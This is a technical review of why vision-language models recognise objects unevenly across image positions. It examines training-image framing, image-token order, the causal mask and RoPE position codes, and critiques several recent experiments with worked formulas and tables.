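Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and the large photograph collections that researchers have compared all contain more objects near the centre than near the edges. This framing bias could explain part of the centre bias that Chew and colleagues found in CLIP. It fits poorly with most of the location gaps in complete models, where performance doesn't peak in the centre. The effect of framing is hard to estimate without training the same model twice, once on ordinary photographs and once on images with evenly placed objects. Fan and colleagues argue from a smaller training experiment that data aren't the cause, but their evidence is too weak to show this.

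### Where objects sit in photographs

Researchers usually measure framing by scaling all images to the same size and plotting the centre of every labelled object. *LVIS* (2019), which introduced a dataset of the same name, found some centre bias in every collection it compared. Objects were most spread out in LVIS and ADE20K, and slightly less so in COCO and Open Images. *Segment Anything* (2023) found a similar order, and its new collection, SA-1B, covers the corners of images better than any of those four. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) found that objects are more centred in two older collections, PASCAL and ImageNet, than in COCO. These comparisons use plots rather than percentages, so they rank the collections but don't show how large the differences are.

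Some of the centring comes from labelling rather than photography, because the main subject gets a label in any collection, while the things around it get one only if the labelling is thorough. LVIS uses photographs from COCO, but its labelled objects are more spread out, probably because its annotators labelled more categories and smaller objects. Objects that fill most of the image are about ten times rarer in LVIS than in COCO. In Open Images, objects in the original validation set, which had 4.9 labelled boxes per image, were more centred than those in the training set, which had 8.4. SA-1B has about 100 software-drawn outlines per image. A caption usually names far fewer objects than any of these datasets label, so what a model learns from captions may be more centred than the photographs themselves.

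Object size also affects where the centres of objects fall. In the average ImageNet category, the object covers 35.8 per cent of the image, compared with 24.1 per cent in PASCAL (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014)). A square object of ImageNet's average size is 60 per cent as wide as a square image, so if the photograph shows all of it, its centre must lie within the middle 40 per cent of the width and height. Even if photographers placed such objects at random, 69 per cent of the centres would fall in the middle ninth of the image. For PASCAL's average size, the figure would be 43 per cent. A map of object centres makes the edges look emptier than they are, because a large object in the middle also covers many of the outer patches.

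Framing also differs between categories. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) plotted the eyes of Tibetan terriers in ImageNet and found regularities in their position and in the distance between them, which indicates the dog's size in the picture. *Corner Cases* (2025) gives each ImageNet category separate scores for centre bias and size bias. It also describes an experiment in which Taesiri and colleagues enlarged test images and had a classifier label crops from different places. The central crop gave the highest accuracy, even in benchmarks built to differ from ImageNet. Each crop filled the classifier's whole input, so the result reflects where the objects were in the photographs, not a weakness of the classifier at the edges of its input.

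Test photographs also tend to have centred objects, so a model could do badly near the edges and still score nearly as well on a standard benchmark. Rizzoli and colleagues cite this as one reason they tested models on evenly placed shapes instead.

All of these are curated collections. CLIP learned from captioned images without labels for object positions, so finding where objects appear in such data would first require running an object detector over a large sample.

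### Three ways that framing could cause a location gap

A simple formula separates the ways in which training data could favour some places. Let E be the number of training images in which an object of category c appears at place x and the caption mentions it:

$$E(c, x) = N\; p(c)\; p(x \mid c)\; m(c, x)$$

N is the number of images, p(c) is the share of images that contain category c, p(x | c) is the share of objects in that category that are at position x, and m is the chance that the caption mentions an object of that category at that position.

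Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs of dogs, with 40 per cent of the dogs in the middle ninth of the image and 5 per cent in the bottom left ninth. If captions mention 90 per cent of the dogs in the middle and 40 per cent of those in the corner, the model gets 3,600 captioned examples of a dog in the middle and 200 in the corner. The positions alone would make the ratio 8 to 1, and the captions raise it to 18 to 1. (These numbers are invented.)

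Accuracy could therefore suffer because few objects of any kind are near the edges, because a particular category is rarely at a particular place, or because captions leave out what is there. Each of these predicts a different pattern, and so does token order:

| Possible cause | Expected pattern of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Few objects near the edges | A peak in the centre for every category |
| Categories with a usual place | A different tilt for each category, such as aeroplanes higher up and shoes lower down |
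| Captions that leave out the periphery | A peak in the centre, especially for small background objects |
| Token order | The same tilt for every category, mainly between top and bottom |

None of the framing explanations gives an obvious reason for a gap between left and right, unless captions also favour one side.

Measured accuracy rarely peaks at the centre. In the test with nine pictures, Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT was more accurate in the centre cell than in the others on average, so the framing of training images could explain part of its accuracy gap between positions. However, LLaVA-v1.6 was less accurate in the centre cell.

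The controlled tests may be a poor way to detect framing effects, though. Few photographs look like a lone star on a plain background. In a grid of nine photographs, each subject is still framed as usual within its own photograph. A framing effect might be stronger in ordinary scenes, where the surroundings also suggest what to expect.

Average maps are even less useful for detecting whether a model has learned where particular categories usually appear. If a model were 10 points better at recognising aeroplanes at the top than at the bottom, and 10 points worse at recognising shoes there, the average over both would show no gap. Researchers could look for this in the nine-picture data without rerunning any model, by sorting the answers according to what the caption describes. They would also need false-alarm rates, because a model that has learned to associate aeroplanes with the top of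 an image may simply report one there more often, even when the object is a bird.

The caption explanation is weaker for LLaVA, because its training dialogues drew on lists of objects as well as captions and so could mention objects the captions left out. But those dialogues would not make up for gaps in the data CLIP had already learned from.

### Can a network recognise objects where it has never seen them?

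The data explanation assumes that a network needs training examples with objects at a given position in the image to do well there. Experiments with convolutional networks, an older kind of vision network that applies the same small filters across the whole image, show that whether a network needs such examples depends on what it learned before.

*Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) trained the VGG16 network on 50 × 50-pixel pictures that always appeared at the left edge of a black 224 × 224-pixel canvas, halfway up. The researchers then tested it on the same pictures all over the canvas. A network trained from scratch was accurate only at the training position, but one pretrained on ImageNet was also highly accurate at other positions.

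A follow-up with more networks, *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021), found the same for most of them. Two design changes to VGG16 meant to make location matter less seemed to help slightly, but pretraining on ImageNet helped much more. The benefit shrank as the images became more complex, with pretrained networks handling new locations less well for ShapeNet objects than for simple handwritten characters.

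The results partly support the data explanation, because they show that earlier training can determine how well a network recognises objects in new locations, even when its design stays the same. But the training that helped was on ImageNet, one of the more centred image collections, so training on centred photographs doesn't necessarily leave a network unable to recognise objects near the edges. Recognising them there may be harder for vision transformers, because they learn a separate position embedding for each patch.

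In *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, Szabó and Horváth (2021) report that the accuracy of convolutional networks drops significantly as an object approaches the edge of the image. They attribute this partly to centred training data and partly to how the networks handle the image border. So even in these simpler networks, a drop near the edges is not enough to show that the data is the cause.

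Random crops during training, a common way to vary where objects appear, aren't a complete remedy either. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* studied networks for which an image and the same image shifted by one pixel were equally likely to appear in training. The researchers embedded test images in a larger frame and shifted them by one pixel. This changed the network's answer about 10 per cent of the time when the embedded image was about 220 pixels in size, and about 30 per cent of the time for modern networks when it was about 100 pixels. One explanation in the 2018 paper is that the networks learned to give the same answer after a shift only for images framed the way photographers frame them. Sudden changes of answer differ from lower accuracy in one region, but they suggest that shifting ordinary photographs may not teach a model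 to handle unusually framed ones.

### Training on synthetic images in V2R-Bench

Fan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of data from those of architecture by training models further. In one experiment, they trained on part of their benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other, they trained on a general set of image instructions with added variations, such as different positions, sizes and rotations.

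The more varied instructions improved robustness only slightly. Training directly on spatial tasks made models better at those tasks, such as reading the coordinates of a point, but no more robust when objects moved or rotated. Models also remained poor at listing the points along a path. Fan and colleagues conclude that the weakness comes from the models' architecture rather than a lack of data.

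Their own explanation for the first result supports the opposite conclusion. They suggest that the varied instructions helped so little because there were too few of them, and that covering the variations fully would take many more images. They don't report the number of training images and steps or which parts of the model they trained. One version of the benchmark lists ten kinds of object, six sizes, eight directions and two kinds of background. That makes 960 combinations, and placing each in 81 positions would take 77,760 images. A model doesn't need to see every combination to generalise, but without knowing the amount of training, readers can't tell whether this model had enough to do so.

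The path results add little. Paths have up to six points, and the strictest measure requires every point to be right. A model that reads 90 per cent of points correctly would get only 53 per cent of six-point paths entirely right if its errors were independent. Fan and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of sustained visual attention, but ordinary errors in reading coordinates would also accumulate along a path. Neither explanation concerns whether accuracy differs between parts of an image.

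A location gap that survives modest fine-tuning can still come from the original training data. In the VGG16 experiments, further training on pictures shown in a single location did not confine the network to that location, which shows how much earlier training can matter. If Fan and colleagues left the vision encoder frozen, fine-tuning could not have changed its features. If fine-tuning had closed the gap, the cause would still have been unclear, because enough additional training might teach a model to compensate for a flaw in its architecture.

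Data and architecture are harder to separate than Fan and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They name the encoder's patches and position embeddings as likely architectural causes. But a vision transformer learns its position embeddings from training images, so a poor embedding for a corner patch could result from a shortage of informative corners in the data. In a figure caption in their appendix, they say that probes on the encoder show location patterns similar to those of complete models, although in the text they cite the same figure as evidence that the encoder relies on context. If the patterns do match, part of the gap arises before the language model, which is consistent with either a data cause or an architectural one.

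It would be more informative to vary the amount of training. Researchers could train all parts of a model on 10,000, 100,000 and a million images with evenly placed objects, and measure accuracy by location each time. A matching set with the same objects in their usual places would show how much of any change came from the additional training alone. If the gap shrank only with the evenly placed objects, a shortage of examples would be a more plausible cause, though only training from the start on such images could settle the question. Existing work on multimodal models has not done this. Zhu, Tao and colleagues varied object positions when they trained their calibration network, but reported only average errors. Chew and colleagues leave stronger variation of images in CLIP's original training to future work.

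### Which object do models describe first?

Captions could also teach a model to describe objects in a particular order. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* joined pictures of two objects side by side and asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to "Describe the image". It tested 50 pairs in both arrangements, so a model that always started with the more interesting object would start on the left half the time. Qwen2.5-VL started on the left in 97 of 100 cases.

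AIN, a model fine-tuned for Arabic, did the same in 97 cases. Arabic is read from right to left, so the paper concludes that reading direction isn't the main cause of the bias and suggests that the architecture may be.

The Arabic test can't support that conclusion. AIN's developers fine-tuned an existing model, which could have already learned to start on the left from captions in English or other left-to-right languages. The paper acknowledges that a model trained only on right-to-left languages would provide better evidence. A language model also receives words in reading order, whichever direction the script runs, so Arabic captions could teach it to start on the right only if the people who wrote them tended to start there. Arabic captions translated from English would probably keep the English order.

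The paper also checked the instructions given to annotators for two datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome, and neither set of instructions tells them to start on the left. PixMo's annotators were told to describe the most noticeable objects first, and Visual Genome's guidelines also emphasise prominent things. The paper notes that this doesn't rule out a habit of starting on the left, because it didn't examine the descriptions themselves. The instructions also give reason to expect captions to neglect the periphery, if annotators find central objects more noticeable.

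The alternative explanation is token order, whose effect should vary by model. The joined image measured 1,024 × 512 pixels. If Qwen2.5-VL makes one token from each 28 × 28 pixel square, as Qwen2-VL does, each row of about 37 tokens spans both pictures, and matching points in the two pictures are about 18 tokens apart. InternVL would probably split the image into two tiles, one for each picture, so all 256 tokens from the left tile would come before any from the right tile.

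The InternVL models did show a larger left–right difference in another part of the study, which compared the lengths of whole answers to prompts asking for a description from left to right or from right to left. On average, InternVL2-8B wrote 473 more characters when going from left to right, while Qwen2-VL-7B wrote 81 more and Qwen2.5-VL-7B 54 more. That fits an effect of token order, but answer length is an indirect measure because it doesn't show which object came first or how much the model wrote about each.

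Other results from the same study show that token order can't fully explain these differences in length. Asking for a structured format reduced InternVL2's difference from 473 to 34 characters, although the image and its tokens stayed the same. When describing pairs of dense screenshots in ordinary text, InternVL3-8B wrote 115 more characters from left to right than from right to left, but in the structured format it wrote 75 fewer. Qwen2.5-VL often started on the left of these screenshots even when told to go from right to left, which suggests a strong habit but doesn't show where the model learned it.

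In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) offer some evidence of how a model might keep track of what to describe next. They gave Qwen2-VL-7B a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one of them. The model computed the missing shape's location in its middle layers, then retrieved its colour and form in later layers. Some attention heads attended mainly to the caption's words for the previous object, apparently to determine the next location. In two-by-two grids, the researchers also swapped the internal location signals of two shapes and asked for the colour of one. The model then gave the other shape's colour in 93 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the pair.

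A model with this mechanism could easily list objects in raster order. But these experiments don't show where such an order would come from, because the caption had already described the other objects and left only one to add. A model could learn which location comes next from captions that run from left to right or from the order of the image tokens.

A picture with one object at the bottom left and another at the top right would help distinguish the two explanations. The top right object comes first in raster order, while a habit of starting on the left favours the bottom left one. Researchers would also need to know which object people mention first in such pictures, since captions may also run from top to bottom. Retraining a model with its image tokens in reverse order avoids this problem because the captions stay the same.

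## What happens when the order of the image tokens is reversed in training?

In 2024, Xing and colleagues trained a model with the image tokens in reverse order, and the area where it recognised objects best moved from the lower part of the image to the upper part. Token order therefore probably causes some of the difference in accuracy between locations, at least in the model they used. But some of the variation stayed the same under both orders, and in three cells along the left edge of their published maps, this part was larger than the part that changed.

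The result comes from a single pair of models, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

### What a reversal can separate

Suppose two models are trained on the same images and text, with the same vision encoder and language model, and differ only in the order of their image tokens. If one does better on objects at the bottom of the image and the other on objects at the top, the token order must be the cause, unless the difference is due to chance variation between training runs. If both do better on objects at the bottom, the cause could be the training images, the encoder, the preprocessing or the test, because the models share all of these.

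In a model with 576 image tokens, like LLaVA-1.5, reversing the raster order puts the bottom-right token first and the top-left token last. The top-left token then comes right before the question and can attend to every image token. The reversal also swaps left and right, but this moves tokens much less than swapping top and bottom.

### The experiment by Xing and colleagues

Xing and colleagues trained both models with the LLaVA recipe, one with the image tokens in raster order and one with the order reversed. They trained each for 20,000 steps using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the language model's original weights fixed.

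They cut 3,000 objects out of photographs along the labelled bounding boxes, so each crop kept a little of its old background. They pasted each crop onto a fixed template at each of 144 positions in a 12 by 12 grid, one position at a time, and asked whether the object was in the image, for a total of 432,000 questions per model. They counted the correct answers at each position.

Both models were more often right about objects in the part of the template whose tokens came last in the sequence. This was the lower part for the raster model and the upper part for the reversed model.

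The experiment supports the claim that token order matters, but not the narrower conclusion by Xing and colleagues that long-term decay affects object hallucination. If the reversal moved the tokens themselves, as their description suggests, it changed both how far each token was from the question and how many other image tokens it could attend to. Either change could explain the result. The language model may also have learned from text to rely more on recent words, and LoRA training may have done little to change this.

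### Splitting the counts into a shared half and an order half

The counts also give a rough idea of how much of the variation comes from order. Let b be the raster model's number of correct answers in a cell and r the reversed model's. Their average, (b + r)/2, captures what the two models have in common. Half their difference, (b − r)/2, captures the effect of order, and is positive where raster order helps and negative where it hurts.

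These are the figures for three cells in the left column:

| Cell | Raster model, b | Reversed model, r | Shared half | Order half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1,013 | 1,226 | 1,119.5 | −106.5 |
| Ninth row | 1,500 | 1,364 | 1,432 | +68 |
| Bottom row | 1,196 | 1,135 | 1,165.5 | +30.5 |

The shared half varies by about 310 answers and the order half by about 175. With 3,000 objects per cell, the standard error of a difference between two cells is about 27 answers for either half, so the choice of objects doesn't explain either range.

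A comparison of variances uses all three cells instead of only the highest and lowest. For any set of cells,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\operatorname{Var}(b)+\operatorname{Var}(r)\big] = \operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{b+r}{2}\right)+\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{b-r}{2}\right)$$

so the average variance of the two maps divides exactly into a shared part and an order part. In these three cells, the shared part is 77 per cent and the order part 23 per cent. Three cells out of 144 can't represent the whole map, and the percentages could be quite different in the middle columns.

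The relative influence of order also depends on which cells one compares. Order matters more between the top and bottom cells, where the raster model found 183 more objects at the bottom than at the top and the reversed model found 91 fewer. Half the difference between these two gaps, 137 objects, is due to order. Their average, 46 objects, is the effect the two models share, and it is less than twice its standard error. Most of the shared variation comes from the ninth row, where both models did much better than at the top or bottom.

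### Order effects that a reversal leaves in place

Some effects of token order can end up in the shared half. Number the cells from 1 to 144 in raster order, and suppose that the count in a cell is the sum of two things: s, which depends on the cell's place in the image, and f(t), which depends on its place t in the sequence. Reversal moves the cell from place t to place 145 − t, so

$$b = s + f(t), \qquad r = s + f(145-t)$$

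and the two halves are

$$\frac{b+r}{2} = s + \frac{f(t)+f(145-t)}{2}, \qquad \frac{b-r}{2} = \frac{f(t)-f(145-t)}{2}$$

The order half therefore includes only differences between the earlier and later parts of the sequence. If a language model used the middle tokens better than those at both ends, the middle tokens would stay in the middle after reversal, and the whole advantage would count as shared.

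The left cell of the ninth row is number 97 in raster order and number 48 in reversed order, fairly close to the middle both times, while the top-left and bottom-left cells are near an end in both orders. An advantage for the middle of the sequence could explain some or even all of the high count in the ninth row. Other possible explanations are the template's background, the encoder, and training photographs in which objects often lie a little below the center of the image.

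Comparing opposite cells would help to separate these explanations. Reversal swaps the top-left cell with the bottom-right one in the token order, and the ninth cell of the left column with the fourth cell of the right column. The f term in the shared half is the same for both cells in such a pair. If the effects simply add up and the two shared halves differ by more than chance, the difference must come from something other than token order.

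The order halves of opposite cells should also be equal in size and opposite in sign. If one model is better everywhere, all the order halves shift by the same amount, so researchers would first need to subtract the average over the whole map. They can do both checks using only the counts Xing and colleagues have published.

### How much one pair of models can show

The large number of questions reduces chance variation in the test results, but not in the training. Even two models trained with the same token order can differ because of their random starting values and the order of their training examples. Xing and colleagues trained one model of each kind and report no error bars, so the variation between runs is unknown.

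The raster model was 6.1 percentage points better at the bottom left than at the top left, and the reversed model was 3.0 points worse. Reversal therefore changed the gap by 9.1 points. If the gap typically varied by two points between training runs, the standard error of this change would be 2.8 points, and the result would be fairly convincing. If it varied by five points, the standard error would be 7.1, and the result could easily be chance. The pattern extends over many cells, but this doesn't settle the question, because all the cells in a map come from the same training run.

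The right answer was always yes, as in the nine-picture test, so the counts show misses but not false alarms. A general tendency to answer yes could also enlarge or shrink the differences between cells. However, the balance between the two halves barely changes when the counts are converted to the z scale, where the range is 0.27 for the shared half and 0.15 for the order half.

The models found only 34 to 50 per cent of the objects in the three cells, whereas published scores for LLaVA-1.5 on ordinary COCO photographs imply hit rates of 73 to 88 per cent. A crop on an unrelated template seems much harder to recognise. Token order may matter more when the model is unsure, so its effect could be smaller in ordinary photographs.

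The result also may not apply to other models. LLaVA-NeXT built on Vicuna was also weak in the top corners, but the versions built on Mistral and Llama 3 did best at the top in the nine-picture test.

### Has anyone repeated the reversal?

The closest follow-up is *MCA-LLaVA* (2025), by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers. They repeat the earlier attention analysis but present no new pair of models with opposite token orders. They averaged LLaVA-1.5's attention from the question to each image token over 3,000 adversarial POPE questions, and found it concentrated at the lower right.

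Zhao and colleagues argue that this pattern comes from the model's internal mechanisms and not from training. Training a model with the image tokens in reverse order would test this directly. If decay with distance alone determines attention, attention in that model should concentrate at the upper left. The blank-image maps by Zhu, Tao and colleagues already cast doubt on that explanation, because attention in mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA-NeXT peaked where decay alone would not predict.

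A suitable dataset for a better test may already exist. In *cca llava*, the code repository for the original study, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) describe more than two million test samples that vary in the object's position and size. They used these samples to compare LLaVA-1.5 with their remedy, which renumbers the image tokens from the edges towards the centre. Running the raster and reversed models on the same samples would show whether the effect of order grows as objects get smaller.

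The order of image tokens in training can affect the performance of image classifiers. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers with six fixed patch orders: row by row, column by column, diagonal, spiral, snake and a Hilbert curve, which winds through the grid so that successive patches stay close together. Even switching from rows to columns changed the performance of some models. But these classifiers are given no question after the image, none of the six orders is a reversed raster, and overall accuracy doesn't show which parts of the image benefit.

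*Pts3D-LLM* (2025) varied the order of tokens in a language model that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes, and averaged the results over five random seeds. With tokens from video frames, the normal patch order did better than a random order redrawn at every pass. With tokens from points in the scene, patch order also did better than random order, but grouping the tokens by object and moving them to the end of the sequence worked best. Scene description performance rose by 3.4 per cent.

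The gain from moving objects to the end fits the result from Xing and colleagues, since the object tokens are then closest to the question and can attend to all the others. However, the change also grouped each object's tokens together, which might help regardless of their position in the sequence. Placing the grouped objects at the beginning would separate the two effects. *Pts3D-LLM* also found that results varied less between seeds with a stable order, which is a reason to measure that variation when comparing token orders.

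### Why reversing a finished model is a different test

Reversing the image tokens only after training would take much less compute, but it would test how a model handles an order it wasn't trained on. The model has already learned which position codes belong to which part of the image, so it may misread the image when they change. Training with reversed tokens lets the model learn the new arrangement.

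Cui and colleagues found that trained models depend strongly on the familiar arrangement of position codes. They rearranged the codes in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 and asked the models which of two objects was further left or right. Across four models, mirroring the codes reversed 84 to 96 per cent of the answers that had matched the image. Other rearrangements that swapped the horizontal order of the objects reversed 60 to 74 per cent, while changes along the vertical axis reversed only 2 to 9 per cent.

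Even rearrangements that kept the objects in the same horizontal order flipped 19 to 50 per cent of the answers, so an unfamiliar arrangement can cause errors by itself. If an already trained model becomes less accurate at the bottom of the image after the token order is reversed, part of the loss may come from the mismatch with its training rather than from the tokens' new positions in the sequence.

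*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) avoids some of this mismatch by giving the model the image twice and reversing the patches and position ids of only the second copy. It tested this on Winoground, where the model must match two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. Reversing the second copy, rather than keeping it in normal order, raised Qwen3-VL's score from 0.403 to 0.410 and lowered Gemma 3's from 0.318 to 0.298.

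The paper predicted that reversal would help only Qwen3-VL, whose image tokens follow a causal mask, because Gemma 3 already lets all tokens of an image attend to each other. With reversal, Qwen3-VL got three more of Winoground's 400 items correct and Gemma 3 got eight fewer, but differences this small are weak evidence for the prediction. A second copy of the image tokens in random order did as well as the reversed one, and *Ask Twice, Look Twice* concludes that the benefit comes from reading the whole image again, in any order. Neither result shows whether accuracy became more even across the image.

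### Training with both token order and framing varied

Reversing the token order alone can't show how much of the shared half comes from how the training images are framed. A fuller experiment would train four kinds of model, one for each combination of token order (raster or reversed) and training images (original or position-balanced). Position-balanced images contain the same objects, spread evenly over the frame.

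The table shows what each cause would predict if a standard model were six points more accurate at the bottom than at the top. The numbers are invented, and a minus sign means that the model does better at the top:

| Cause of the gap | Original images, raster | Original images, reversed | Balanced images, raster | Balanced images, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token order | +6 | −6 | +6 | −6 |
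| Framing of the multimodal training images | +6 | +6 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoder, preprocessing or test | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| Token order, if balanced training can compensate | +6 | −6 | +1 | −1 |

The last row describes an interaction that neither change could reveal alone. Tokens early in the sequence might be harder for a model to use, but it could learn to use them well if enough training examples required it. In that case, the architecture would cause the gap, but better data could still close it.

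The result is likely to be a mixture of an order effect and a shared effect. In the left column of the maps from Xing and colleagues, the gaps between bottom and top were +6.1 and −3.0 points, which corresponds to an order effect of 4.6 points and a shared effect of 1.5 points. If the shared effect is real, the models with balanced images would show whether it comes from framing.

Balancing object positions without changing anything else about the images is the hard part. To balance left and right, researchers could mirror half of the photographs and swap the words "left" and "right" in the text, leaving out pictures that contain writing. Turning photographs upside down would balance top and bottom but create unnatural scenes. It would be better to crop each large photograph so that the objects are evenly spread. The comparison set would use crops of the same size that keep the usual framing,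 so objects would have the same size and resolution in both sets. The text would have to omit anything that a crop removed.

Even perfectly balanced images wouldn't remove every effect of framing. If the vision encoder stays frozen, as in LLaVA, it keeps whatever it learned from CLIP's training photographs, and that influence would look like a flaw in the encoder itself. Separating the two would require retraining the encoder on balanced images, which would take far more compute than fine-tuning a language model.

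Each of the four conditions also needs several training runs. If the gap varies by two points between runs, three runs per condition (12 in all) would measure the effect of reversal on the gap with a standard error of about 1.2 points. The standard error for the interaction would be about 2.3 points, so the experiment could fail to detect a small one. The test should include lookalike objects at every position, to measure false alarms as well as misses.

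Training a model with a third token order would make the test much stronger. If the model reads the image column by column, from left to right, the tokens on the right come last. A gap caused by token order should then appear between left and right, while a gap caused by framing or by the encoder should stay between top and bottom. A change from a top-bottom gap to a left-right gap would be hard to explain by anything but token order.

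Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT may be the most informative model to start with, as it was 13.8 points more accurate in the top row than in the bottom row of the nine-picture test. If token order causes that gap, reversed training should make the model more accurate in the bottom row. That would mean the language model favours early tokens, the opposite of what Xing and colleagues found, and long-term decay could not explain the gap. If the model were still more accurate in the top row, the cause would more likely be the data, the encoder or the test.

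## Is the causal mask or the position code responsible?

It isn't yet clear whether the causal mask or the position code is responsible. Long-term decay in the position code can't explain why some models do best at the top of the image, where the tokens are furthest from the question. The causal mask could explain accuracy gaps in either direction, but nobody has shown that it does. Researchers have changed the mask and the position code separately in trained models, but they measured whether this changed answers about left, right, up and down, not how accurate the models were in each part of the image.

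### What each explanation predicts

If attention decays with distance, the question tokens attend least to the top rows of the image, so accuracy should be lowest there and rise towards the bottom.

The causal mask has two opposing effects on tokens at the top of an image. These tokens can't attend to the rest of the image, which may make them harder to interpret and should lower accuracy there. But every later image token can attend to them, so their information spreads through the sequence, which should raise accuracy.

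A simplified model gives an idea of how strong the second effect could be. Suppose that in one layer each image token keeps a share 1 − a of its own content and takes the share a from the average of all the image tokens it can attend to, including itself. A question token then attends equally to all N image tokens. The original content of token j reaches the question with the weight

$$W_j = \frac{1}{N}\left[\,1 - a + a\sum_{i=j}^{N}\frac{1}{i}\,\right]$$

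For LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens and a = 0.1, the weights relative to the average are:

| Position in the image | Relative weight |
|---|---|
| Top left | 1.59 |
| Top right | 1.22 |
| Row 12, column 12 | 0.97 |
| Bottom left | 0.90 |
| Bottom right | 0.90 |

The top-left token has 77 per cent more weight than the bottom-right one, even though the question attends to both equally and the model has no position code. Text before the image weakens this effect because the first image token is no longer first in the sequence. With 35 text tokens before the image, the advantage would shrink to 32 per cent.

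Real attention is far from uniform, so these figures aren't estimates for any actual model. But they show that the mask can favour the top of the image, which is the opposite of what decay predicts. This could explain why Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT was about 14 points more accurate in the top row than in the bottom row. The mask could also explain a weak top row, as in the raster model trained by Xing and colleagues, if the lack of later context mattered more. Because the mask could explain both patterns, its role is hard to test with accuracy maps alone.

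### Why the RoPE bound doesn't force attention to decay

The theoretical case for decay rests on an upper bound that Su and colleagues derived for RoPE. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Distance*, give it as

$$\left|q^{\top} R_{\Delta}\, k\right| \;\le\; C\,\big(|S_1| + |S_2| + \dots + |S_{d/2}|\big), \qquad S_j = e^{i\theta_1\Delta} + \dots + e^{i\theta_j\Delta}$$

where Δ is the distance n − m and C depends on the query and key. Each term of S is an arrow of length 1 that turns with distance. The arrows line up at distance zero and partly cancel at greater distances. Chen and colleagues conclude that this cancellation strictly drives attention down as distance grows.

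That conclusion is too strong, because the upper bound on a score can fall without the score itself falling. If a matching query and key used only the slowest-rotating of 64 coordinate pairs, their score would drop by 0.2 per cent over 576 positions.

A head can even favour distant tokens. For a single pair, the contribution to the score is

$$|q|\,|k|\cos(\theta\Delta - \alpha)$$

where α is the angle between query and key before the rotation. If α is zero, the contribution starts to fall immediately. But training can set α to any value. In the 44th pair, which turns by about 0.002 radians per place, a suitable α puts the peak at 576 places. The contribution from an adjacent token is then only 38 per cent of that from the top-left corner of the image.

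The bound also limits the size of the score but not its sign. Suppose a head gives a nearby token a score of −2 and an identical distant token a score of −1. The size has halved, as decay would require, but after the softmax the distant token gets about 2.7 times as much weight as the near one. Researchers therefore have to measure whether attention decays in a trained model.

### How Zhu and colleagues changed their diagnosis

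Zhu and colleagues have proposed both explanations. In the first version of their paper, they blamed the position code. They argued that the vision encoder has already related the patches to each other, so all image tokens should contribute equally to the model's understanding of the text. RoPE prevents this by making attention depend on distance. To fix this, they gave every image token the same position id.

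The revised version attributes the effect of position to the causal mask. It argues that image tokens gradually lose access to information about the whole image as they pass through the language model's layers. "Lose" is misleading, because the mask only stops a token from gathering more information from later parts of the image and doesn't remove anything the encoder put into it.

The accuracy maps are compatible with both the earlier and the later diagnosis. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, the nine accuracies before any remedy are identical in the two versions.

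Both versions reject long-term decay as the explanation because accuracy doesn't follow token distance. The nine-picture results support that conclusion, but they don't rule out the position code, because trained attention heads can favour particular distances.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the nine-picture test on Qwen2.5-VL at several resolutions. A higher resolution produces more image tokens, so if decay caused the gap, the positions furthest from the question should do relatively worse at high resolution. But the pattern stayed largely the same, and those positions did relatively worse at low resolution.

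However, Qwen2.5-VL is a poor choice for this test because its position ids never produce the long distances over which decay might matter. Each id has separate numbers for time, row and column. The time number is the same for all tokens of an image, and the text after the image continues from the highest number used. An image of 840 × 840 pixels gives 30 × 30 tokens, so the top-left token is 30 places from the question by row and by column, rather than 900. Doubling the image's width and height would quadruple the number of tokens but increase these distances only to 60.

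Low resolution also makes all nine pictures harder to recognise, which could widen a gap whatever its cause. The same test on a model with one-dimensional position ids, such as InternVL3, would be more informative.

### AGCI: adding an average of the whole image

To support their new diagnosis, Zhu and colleagues offer a second remedy, Adaptive Global Context Injection (AGCI). It adds an average of all the image tokens to each one. For L image tokens v, the calculation is

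$$g = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} v_i, \qquad w_i = \cos(v_i, g), \qquad v_i' = v_i + \lambda\,(1 - w_i)\,g$$

The more a token already resembles the average, the less of g it receives. With λ = 0.5, a token with a cosine similarity of 0.9 receives 5 per cent of g, and one with a similarity of 0.4 receives 30 per cent. Zhu and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for every model except LLaVA-v1.6, for which they used 0.3. They then fine-tuned each model with LoRA on 10,000 examples from LLaVA's training data so that it could adapt to the altered tokens.

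In the nine-picture test, average accuracy rose with AGCI for every model, and for most models accuracy also became more even across the cells. The largest published gain is for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 70.1 to 86.1 per cent, and the gap between its best and worst cells fell from 3.2 to 1.1 points. For the 32-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 1.2 points, but the gap grew from 1.6 to 1.8. The paper gives Qwen3-VL's average after AGCI as 87.44 per cent, but the model's scores for the nine cells average 78.44.

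AGCI changes neither the mask nor the position ids, so the cases where it works don't show that the mask is the cause. It also doesn't give more help to the tokens that can attend to less of the image because of the mask. A bottom-right token can already attend to the whole image, but it receives as much of the average as a top-left token with the same cosine similarity.

AGCI could also reduce a gap not caused by the mask. In the nine-picture test, about a ninth of the average comes from the matching picture, so every image token receives a trace of it. A model that relies too much on one part of the image could then find some evidence of the match there, whatever the cause of that reliance. According to a similar argument in the appendix, whichever tokens a model relies on most will carry at least as much useful information as before, which would help with any uneven reliance.

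The mathematical result in that appendix is also weaker than it looks. It compares the information in a single image token with the combined information in the altered token and the average. Adding a second source can't reduce the total information, so the inequality would hold even with λ = 0, when AGCI does nothing.

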